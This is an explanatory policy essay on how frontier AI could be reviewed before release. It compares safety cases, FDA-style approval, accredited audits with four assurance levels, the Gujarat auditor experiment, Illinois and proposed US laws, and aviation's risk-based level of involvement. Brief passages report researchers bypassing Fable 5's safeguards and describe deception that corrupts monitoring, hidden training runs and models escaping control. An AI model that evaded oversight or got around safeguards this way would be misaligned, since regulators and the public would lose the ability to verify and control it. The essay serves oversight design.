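Britain has not had another platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the new regulations worked. Suppose that before 1993 such disasters happened at a rate of one every 20 years, which is about what a single disaster in the early decades of North Sea oil would suggest. If the regulations had not changed that rate, the chance of no disaster in the next 33 years would still be e^(−33/20), or about 19%.

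Offshore safety in Britain and Norway may have improved for reasons unrelated to safety cases, such as better equipment and the shock of earlier accidents. In 1989, before it had any safety-case regulations, Britain required emergency shut-off valves on offshore pipelines, which addressed one cause of the Piper Alpha deaths. Norway does not ask operators to submit a safety case for acceptance, and it has had no comparable disaster since 1980, when the *Alexander L. Kielland* rig capsized and killed 123 people.

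Smaller failures are more common and so easier to study. Between 2004 and 2007 HSE inspected nearly 100 British offshore installations, all of which needed an accepted safety case to operate, and found that safety-critical equipment was badly maintained on many of them. The government's 2020 review of *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* recommended keeping the regulations, but that policy judgement doesn't measure how many accidents they prevented.

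Research on safety cases in general is no more decisive. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins report many claims by supporters that safety cases bring benefits, and many anecdotes from people who doubt they are worth their substantial cost. They add that other safety activities face similar questions. The evidence is compatible with public assessment working well, but it doesn't show how many lives assessment saves, or how much of any benefit comes from the regulator's power to refuse approval and how much from making companies write the case.

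### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks that safety cases can do harm. Someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence, notice it more readily and explain away evidence against it, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias. Writing the argument down can also make the writers more confident in it, whether or not it is true. In her view, engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) compares safety cases with other ways of certifying dangerous systems, which differ in how officials reach a decision and what evidence they require.

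Her critics and supporters both cite the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case was less than two years old. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing it had assumed from the start that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, handed it over with more than 40% of the hazards still unresolved, and the Ministry of Defence accepted it. As *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) recounts, Haddon-Cave concluded that the case had missed the key dangers and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses the accident to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees spend their time writing elaborate safety arguments and do little to make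 anything safer.

Hobbs (2015) goes further than Leveson in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, citing research which suggests that it is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias. Another engineer, replying to Leveson on a mailing list in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, sees no difference in practice. The reply observes that some companies present the same evidence about the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to safety-case regulators, and reports noticing no systematic bias among the assessors who worked with safety cases. This is one engineer's experience, but it is fair to point out that every applicant wants a favourable answer, whatever the document is called. Habli and colleagues accept that the worry about confirmation bias is credible, but reject some other complaints, such as the claim that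 companies write safety cases only at the end of development.

The usual remedy is to make someone look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim or the step from the evidence to the conclusion. The developer can do some of this itself, but a reviewer who gains nothing from a favourable answer is more likely to do it properly. Leveson's objection therefore counts heavily against deferring to a developer's case and much less against having a regulator examine one. The Nimrod review shows that the regulator needs its own list of hazards before it opens the case, because a reviewer who checks only the hazards in the document will never find one that the developer left out.

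### Approval regulation for AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is probably the best-known public assessor, and its most famous refusal shows the effect of placing the burden of proof on the applicant. In September 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law at the time, the drug could go on sale automatically unless the FDA objected within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge, found the evidence of safety inadequate and asked for more, and the 60 days restarted each time the company resubmitted. She had no proof that thalidomide damaged unborn children, but she didn't need it to withhold approval. By the time that proof arrived from Europe in late 1961, the drug had injured thousands of babies in other countries and still had no American approval.

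The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell asked in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) whether the same approach would suit frontier models. They define approval regulation as a system that requires a minimum of experiments and makes a government licence depend, at least partly, on the results. They find several places where it fits badly:

- A drug is a fixed molecule, whereas it is hard to say where one AI model ends and another begins.
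- A drug trial looks for effects that doctors know how to measure. With frontier AI, nobody can list all the possible harms, let alone give each a probability.
- The harm from a model can spread to people who never used it.
- One company may train a model, another modify it and a third build it into a product, so it isn't obvious who should hold the licence or what it should cover.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval. They expect governments to learn from lighter forms of AI regulation and from better testing methods, and think some of these difficulties may shrink as a result. The second difficulty is the most serious for a regulator that has to act now. If no experiment can show that a model is acceptably safe, a strict approval rule would block every frontier model, and a lenient one would license models on weak evidence. The third difficulty arguably strengthens the case for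 public approval, because people outside the transaction have no other protection.

A licence to sell also comes too late to prevent harm during development. The company behind thalidomide had given samples to more than 1,000 American doctors for what it called clinical trials, and some of their patients had babies with birth defects. An AI developer might likewise use a dangerous model internally for months before asking for permission to release it.

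### Access and withdrawal in the United States

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It tells agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer releases a model to other "trusted partners", which may be well before the public can use it. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026).

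The order gives officials access and lets them advise, but it gives them no power to refuse a release. It states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

Ten days later the Commerce Department stopped two models anyway. It used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks Anthropic had meant to prevent. A White House official said anonymously that the controls were a last resort after hours of asking the company to cooperate. Anthropic replied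 that other models on the market could already do the same things. According to Hendrix (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, the company also disputed that one narrow way around the safeguards justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users.

Demir (2026), in *Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to remove AI models*, relays an Axios report in which an unnamed source said that Anthropic had completed the government's tests before release and received approval to deploy Fable. If that is right, officials tested the model, approved it and reversed their decision within days, without a published standard that anyone could hold them to. The Commerce Department lifted the controls after 19 days. In return, Anthropic agreed in private negotiations to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with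 the government on future models.

This episode gives some support to the case for public assessment, because it shows that a government can stop a model quickly when it wants to. It gives much less support to the argument that people at risk are entitled to an accountable decision. Offshore operators can read the principles that inspectors will apply to their safety cases, but neither Anthropic nor the public could have read the Commerce Department's. The Atlantic Council also considers export controls the wrong tool, because they normally target a defined use, such as developing a weapon, and do not take a whole service offline.

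The framework was reportedly complete in early August, but the administration did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only. Conner's Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), also describes it as de facto licensing and notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers. OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6 for two weeks. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes the June order as an example of governing by executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

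Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published test of hacking ability could help attackers or let developers train models to pass it. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that officials have long published the thresholds in encryption export rules, such as key length, while keeping their assessment methods classified. An AI regulator could do the same, and also publish its deadlines and the possible outcomes of a review. De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable in principle.

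### Proposals for a power to refuse

Two days before the Commerce Department's order, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party. He went further in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable but outlines a law that would restrict what frontier companies may do, including before release. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside bodies would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and regulators could block a release, training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.

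Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days applies to a narrower activity. A developer with a model much more capable than its predecessors could not use it to help build the next generation until the wait ended, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. The aim is to prevent a chain of AI systems that each build their successor with no human taking part. Unlike the June order, which gives officials 30 days of access to a model, the proposed wait restricts the developer. It would give reviewers little unless the law also gave them access and something to decide at the end.

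WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei would also let regulators block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety. He proposes no figures for the thresholds and would leave an agency to set them.

Bills before Congress, and a draft that Anthropic circulated there in October, would divide power over AI development and release differently. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would make government testing a condition of deployment. The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). CNA's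 *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic's draft would have the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model.

| | Access to the model or evidence | Power to stop the activity | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| British offshore and nuclear regulation | Compulsory | Yes, before it starts and afterwards | The company |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | None | Nobody |
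| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Compulsory | Over developers that do not take part in testing | The developer must take part, but the summary mentions no standard it must pass |
| Frontier Act | Compulsory audits and assessments | Yes, for an "imminent catastrophic risk" | The government |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Compulsory independent evaluation | Only through a federal judge, for a foreseeable and imminent risk | The government |
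| Amodei's November outline | Compulsory testing | Yes, including over training and internal use | Above a capability threshold, apparently the developer |

The last column matters most for severe risks. Kelsey could hold back thalidomide because the company's evidence was inadequate. Under a law that required her to show an imminent risk, she would have had to let it through. An AI regulator under such a law would likewise have to allow a release if it found the developer's safety case unconvincing but could not prove that a catastrophe was imminent. The power to intervene in an emergency is useful, but it leaves the ordinary decision to release with the developer.

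Amodei's outline is closer to the British model than his company's draft is. Under the draft, the risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. Critics want more than either the outline or the draft offers. Representative Greg Casar responded that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

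The writer Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of Amodei's outline but doubts that the testing would constrain developers much. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he notes that the major developers already test their models and let outsiders test them. A company could write a risk report that met the legal requirements but revealed very little. He asks who would audit the reports and decide whether they were good enough. A public regulator could do both if it could hire qualified staff, but the outline also allows licensed private bodies to do the testing.

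## The case for accredited outside reviewers

A government that wants its own staff to test frontier models has to recruit from the same small pool of specialists as the AI companies, which pay much more. A private reviewer can offer better salaries than a ministry, hire quickly and apply what it learns at one developer to the next. It also has less reason than the developer's own staff to want a model released. Supporters of outside review want accredited organisations of this kind to check developers' safety claims, and to lose their accreditation if they do the job badly.

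*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) develops this argument in detail, and much of it concerns secrecy. A sceptic may need to know exactly how a safeguard works, but publishing the details could help an attacker get around it. A company already shows confidential records to financial auditors and potential buyers under nondisclosure agreements, sometimes only on the company's premises. An AI auditor could see a developer's secrets on similar terms and publish only its conclusions.

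Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, because even an accurate audit of one model can miss risks. The company may have a riskier model that it uses only internally, or it may loosen a filter the week after the tests. It may also protect its public service well but its stored weights badly, so that a thief could run the model without the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change. This would make it easier to apply offshore-style acceptance to models that change constantly, since only some changes would reopen the review.

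Outside evaluation fell well short of this in December 2025. Most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user and did not retest a model after the company updated it. Some of the paper's authors work for AI evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, that would gain business if governments adopted the proposal, which is a reason to look closely at what an audit can establish.

### Four levels of assurance

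Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the reviewer can find out for itself. They call the grades AI Assurance Levels.

A level 1 audit takes a few weeks or months and covers one system. The reviewer sends prompts to several versions of the model, with the safety filters on and off, and reads the reasoning the model writes before it answers. The reviewer also sees a few internal documents and interviews some senior staff. It might then report that, in three weeks, it found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks.

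At level 2 the reviewer spends months at the company and has partial access to the model's internal workings. The reviewer can also see samples of the training and testing logs, read the full safety case and talk to staff in several departments. The reviewer repeats some of the company's tests to see whether the company ran them as described, and checks that the model under review is the one customers use.

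Level 3 would bring in several auditors for years, with complete access to the models and their training data and authority to investigate any decision. They would track how much computing power the company uses, because a large secret training run would leave some of it unaccounted for. Level 4 is meant for a company or country that is trying hard to cheat. It would add surprise inspections, tamper-evident records, physical tests of chips and rewards for whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an agreement between the United States and China on AI safety might need this much verification.

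| Level | Can detect | Cannot detect | Takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the documents | Abilities that only skilled prompting brings out; practice that differs from the documents; concealment | Most of what the company tells it | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Negligence; selective reporting of test results; broken rules in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | That the sample is representative and the company is not actively deceiving it | $1 million or more |
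| 3: high | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties; compromised hardware | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Very little | Several million dollars a year |

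The cost estimates are rough, as Brundage and colleagues stress, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. A $5 million audit would be 1% of yearly revenue for a developer that brings in $500 million, and the leading companies bring in far more.

Feasibility is a bigger problem. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only level 1 achievable. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They expected level 2 to become possible by the middle of the year. They judged levels 3 and 4 not yet technically or organisationally feasible, but thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year if significant investment began soon. They recommended level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

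A level 1 auditor relies mostly on the developer, so a regulator that relies on the audit does too. This may be good enough for everyday failures, since a careless company has little reason to hide its carelessness from a reviewer it invited. It is much less adequate for a catastrophic risk that the developer has a strong commercial reason to play down. Brundage and colleagues accept that even a level 3 audit would not satisfy a very sceptical reader when the stakes are very high.

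### Who chooses and pays the reviewer

An outside review is more reliable than the developer's own assessment only if the reviewer is less biased than the developer, and a company that hires its own reviewer can hire a more lenient one next year. Agreeing in advance on a fee that doesn't depend on the result helps a little. But as Brundage and colleagues point out, the reviewer may still expect future work, or access to the next model, to depend on a favourable report.

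Suppose a reviewer has *n* clients that each pay the same. If it reports a serious fault honestly, it loses that client. If it hides the fault and someone catches it, it loses its accreditation and with it every client. Let *q* be the chance that someone catches it. Honesty leaves the reviewer with *n* − 1 clients, and dishonesty leaves it with (1 − *q*)*n* on average, so honesty pays better when

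*q* × *n* > 1.

A reviewer with ten clients will be honest if the chance of getting caught is above 10%, but with three clients the chance has to be above a third. Similarly, rules in some countries treat a financial auditor's independence as threatened when a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below such a limit, because there are so few frontier developers. An alternative is to stop the developer from choosing or paying the reviewer, so that the reviewer doesn't lose a client by reporting honestly.

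### The Gujarat experiment

Economists have tested this alternative on factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure a plant's emissions three times a year and report to the state's pollution regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to requalify every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing a false report.

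In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that the plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480 at the time) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

With the regulator's help, the researchers ran an experiment in 2009 and 2010 on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They put a random half of the plants under a new system, which changed four things:

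- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

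Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

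The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more violations under the new one. The improvement therefore came from the change in incentives rather than from better firms joining the new system.

Six months after the last audits, plants under the new system polluted less than plants under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings.

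The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters. Accurate reports put them at the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than one and a half times over it. Better audits changed behaviour where plants expected the regulator to act on them, which suggests that outside reviewers of AI would also need the backing of a regulator with enforcement powers.

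Duflo and colleagues could not tell how much each of the four changes contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably helped. Some false reporting continued under the new system, and over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with the auditors. The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

An AI regulator could copy much of this by assigning reviewers, paying them from a levy on developers and having a second team repeat some of their tests. The second team would catch a reviewer that had invented a result or skipped a test, but repeating tests would not be enough to check a reviewer's judgement that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is acceptably low. Reviewers also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors to complicated clients for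 more than a year at a time.

### The adviser that signed off the Nimrod case

The Nimrod disaster shows that a reviewer can fail even when the developer does not pay it. QinetiQ, a defence technology company that had been part of the Ministry of Defence until 2001, was the independent adviser on BAE Systems' safety case. It worked for the ministry, which was BAE's customer and had a strong interest in a sound case.

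BAE had left many hazards unresolved, including the risk of a catastrophic fire around a hot-air duct, according to the extract from the official review in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave both the ministry and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the task properly. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ then signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports, and that it had sent a poorly briefed representative to the meeting where the ministry was to accept them.

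QinetiQ could have avoided this mistake without level 3 access, because anyone who read the reports could have seen how many hazards remained open. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes that the Nimrod Review criticised ten people by name at the ministry, BAE and QinetiQ. In a statement that December, Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including one for a new independent authority for military airworthiness (Haddon-Cave, *Nimrod Review*, 2009).

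Repeat measurements like Gujarat's might have exposed an adviser like QinetiQ, since they show whether the reviewer did the work at all. Brundage and colleagues propose a permanent body that would inspect AI auditors' work and could revoke their accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States set up after the Enron accounting scandal. One way to inspect an audit would be to have a second auditor repeat it with the same access.

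### Illinois's compliance audits

Much outside review of American developers is still voluntary, so it may not happen. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and can appoint some of its directors, could have requested an external review of the report. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so, and he thinks it should at least request one next time. The trust would have been a more independent client than the company's managers, but a review after publication would have come too late to correct the report before anyone relied on it.

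Illinois will be the first state to require outside audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law in July 2026, and the audits begin on 1 January 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says the delay gives the field about a year and a half to build expertise.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but cannot make the payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience of working with specialists in frontier AI safety. It can see all the materials it reasonably needs, but the developer may require it to read them on the premises and take no copies. The lead auditor must sign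 the report, as QinetiQ's adviser signed off the Nimrod safety case.

The auditor has to decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, mainly by writing a safety framework, following it and making the required disclosures. A developer could pass with danger thresholds that are far too high, as long as it kept to them. The act does not require the auditor to test a model or judge whether the safety case for it is sound. It does call for a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, which might reveal, for example, that the staff responsible for safety have no real authority.

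The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. It also sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, so officials may not see the parts that the developer considers trade secrets. A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The maximum first fine is about what Brundage and colleagues expect one level 2 audit to cost.

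### Anthropic's draft bill

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would give outside reviewers a larger role. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess the leading developers and their models. CNA reports that an evaluator that found an imminent danger of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing its assessment. If the 72 hours start only then, an evaluator could discover a danger early in a months-long review and have no duty to report it until the end.

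The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model. As in Illinois, the developer would choose and pay the evaluator, but the payment could not depend on the findings.

| | Gujarat's experimental system | Illinois, from 2028 | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer | The researchers, at random | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays | A central fund | The developer | The developer |
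| Who may do the work | Auditors certified by the regulator | Any competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
| What the reviewer assesses | Emissions | Compliance with the act, and internal controls | The developer and its models |
| Who gets the findings | The plant and the regulator | The developer; the state and the public get redacted copies | The Commerce Department gets any finding of imminent danger within 72 hours |

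Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft pretty reasonable and credited Anthropic with going further than its rivals. He also praised it for keeping auditors employed continuously, which would move a little way towards level 3. But the draft would register evaluators without licensing them. Bullock predicts, in comments quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Roughly the same thing happened in Gujarat even though auditors there had to hold certificates, so licensing alone would probably not be enough.

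Other critics focus on what would happen after an evaluator warned of a danger. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the Commerce Department would have to show in detail why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and that the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer. He thinks the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, and Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that this excludes harms such as AI-powered fraud.

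Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the draft would also override state rules on outside audits. If Congress passed the bill before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wants in law. In the statement Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Cimino argues that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. He compares it to emergency powers over workplace and chemical hazards, and accepts that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power when it should. He also says Anthropic took the harm threshold from California law and that it is probably time to reconsider it. The company plans to rewrite the section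 on state law to clarify that states can keep setting standards for independent evaluators.

The Commerce Department's sudden shutdown of Fable 5 gives some weight to the worry about abuse. Bullock concedes that a president who disliked a particular AI company could easily misuse a broad emergency power. Mowshowitz answers that workplace and chemical accidents are ordinary dangers, while some mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. He does welcome one change, which would let a court halt a model that a company uses only internally. He also warns that an evaluator picked by the developer might be the government's only source of information from inside the company. A lenient evaluator would then do more damage than it would if the regulator had its own inspectors, because the department would have no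 other evidence to take to a judge.

Cimino says that Anthropic is still considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which developers look for a lenient reviewer. The Gujarat experiment suggests assigning evaluators to developers and paying the evaluators from a common fund. Illinois already has part of what such a fund would need, since its emergency management agency can charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the act.

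## The case for setting review by severity, novelty and track record

A safety case for a frontier model can contain dozens of claims, and a regulator would have too few evaluators to check every one, even if it assigned them to developers and paid them from a common fund. Reviewers will therefore take many claims on trust under any law. Supporters of the fourth view want regulators to choose those claims deliberately, and to look hardest where a hidden mistake is most likely and would do the most harm.

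Suppose there is a probability *p* that a claim is wrong without the developer knowing it, and that the mistake would cause harm *H*. Checking the claim takes *c* hours and catches a mistake with probability *d*. Each hour of checking then prevents an expected harm of

*d* × *p* × *H* / *c*.

The regulator should start with the claims for which this figure is highest. It might have 100 claims that take equally long to check, and enough staff to check ten. Ninety are routine, each with a 1% chance of a mistake that would do 1 unit of harm. The other ten are unusual, each with a 10% chance of a mistake that would do 10 units. The expected harm is 0.9 units from the routine claims and 10 from the unusual ones, or 10.9 in total. If checking always catches mistakes, checking ten claims at random would prevent 1.09 units on average, and checking the ten unusual ones would prevent 10, about nine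 times as much.

This works only if the regulator can tell in advance which claims are unusual. Aircraft regulators in Europe and Britain have published a method for doing this.

### Scarce inspectors in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs. The manufacturer has to show that its design meets every applicable requirement, and the agency verifies part of the submission. EASA's *Embodiment of Level of Involvement (LOI) requirements into Part-21* (2015) acknowledges that the agency had never had enough staff to investigate every detail of every project. Its engineers had no common criteria for what to check and used their own judgement, so manufacturers could not see how the engineers chose.

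The shortage looked likely to get worse because aircraft were becoming more complex, the United Nations' aviation body expected air traffic to double by 2030, and EASA could not count on a larger budget. EASA therefore proposed to write the criteria into law. It insisted that it would not reduce the total amount of checking, but would direct more of it to the riskiest parts of each project. A year later, EASA's *Embodiment of level of involvement requirements into Part-21* (2016) described partial verification as normal practice worldwide.

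The authority's "level of involvement" is how much of the applicant's evidence it verifies itself, and how deeply. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) kept the European method after Brexit. The legal rule, *21.B.100 Level of involvement*, requires the CAA to consider how likely the applicant is to have missed a failure to comply, and how much that failure could matter. The detailed instructions are in the CAA's *Level of involvement (LoI) in a certification project*.

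### How the method works

The applicant first divides its evidence into items that the authority can assess separately, such as the tests and analyses for one system, and proposes a level of involvement for the authority in each. The authority then makes its own decision in three steps.

**Step 1** rates how likely the item is to contain a failure to comply that the applicant has not noticed. This rating is separate from the chance of an accident, and depends on the applicant's performance and on whether the item is novel or complex.

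The authority rates a company's performance based on its audits of the company, the company's earlier projects and the opening phase of the current project. It shares the ratings with the company and can give different ratings for different technical fields. If an item involves several fields, the authority normally uses the lowest rating. It rates a new company's performance as "unknown", which counts the same as low.

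An item is novel if it is new to the industry, to the applicant or to the authority's own experts. New methods of proof also count, such as replacing a physical test with a simulation. A familiar item can count too if the company has failed to pass on its know-how internally.

An item is complex if, for example, the test results need a lot of interpretation, the requirement calls for a subjective judgement, or the analysis is sensitive to its assumptions and could leave only a small safety margin.

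| Applicant's performance | Neither novel nor complex | Novel or complex, but not both | Both novel and complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Very low | Low | Medium |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
| Low or unknown | Medium | High | High |

**Step 2** combines this likelihood with severity. An item is critical if, for example, a system failure could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition for the aircraft, or if the item noticeably affects the pilots' displays, controls or alerts. If the severity is unclear early in a project, the authority should estimate it cautiously and revise the estimate later.

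| Likelihood of an unnoticed failure to comply | Item is not critical | Item is critical |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Class 1 | Class 1 |
| Low | Class 1 | Class 2 |
| Medium | Class 2 | Class 3 |
| High | Class 3 | Class 4 |

**Step 3** sets the checks for each risk class. In class 1, the authority verifies none of the applicant's evidence for the item. In class 2, it reviews a small portion of the data and attends few tests or none. In class 3, it reviews a large amount of data and attends some tests. In class 4, it also examines in detail how the applicant interpreted the results and takes part in many of the tests.

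Specialists adapt these checks to their own fields. According to a memorandum from EASA (2024), experts audit class 2 software items from their desks, also visit the company once for class 3, and typically visit twice for class 4. To check an aircraft's handling, the agency's own crew flies a few of the planned test points in class 2 and many in class 4.

### Four critical items

Suppose that four items all concern systems whose failure could bring down an aircraft.

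- A manufacturer with a high rating submits a simple mechanical part of a kind it has certified many times by the same tests. The likelihood of an unnoticed failure to comply is very low, so the item is in class 1 and the authority verifies nothing.
- The same manufacturer submits a computer that controls the engines. It has certified similar computers before, so the item is complex but not novel. The likelihood is low, which puts the item in class 2.
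- The manufacturer then proposes a hydrogen fuel system, which is both novel and complex. The likelihood is medium and the item is in class 3.
- A start-up with no record proposes the same fuel system. The likelihood is now high, so the item is in class 4.

Severity is the same in all four cases, but the checks range from none to extensive. A non-critical item can get more attention than a critical one. A novel and complex but non-critical item from the start-up would be in class 3, two classes above the established manufacturer's critical mechanical part.

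The applicant's record can affect an item's class more than severity does. Changing an item from non-critical to critical raises it by one class in eight of the nine combinations of performance, novelty and complexity, and leaves it in class 1 in the ninth. Changing the applicant's performance from high to low can raise an item by two classes.

The split between critical and non-critical items is fairly crude, and EASA uses four grades of severity for software. At a high likelihood, the least severe grade is in class 2 and the most severe is in class 4. But at a very low likelihood, all four grades are in class 1, including the grade for software whose failure could destroy the aircraft.

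Under this method, the CAA must always be involved in certain matters, such as an aircraft's airworthiness limitations and the parts of a new flight manual that need its approval. It can also raise or lower a class if it records its reasons.

### What the industry objected to

When EASA consulted companies on its detailed criteria, the French aircraft maker Dassault Aviation called the process too complex and asked for a complete revision. Dassault argued that a major modification often involves something complex or critical, so classes 1 and 2 would almost never apply. It said companies would do extra paperwork and then negotiate with the agency's specialists as before. It wanted fewer classes and more weight on the applicant's experience.

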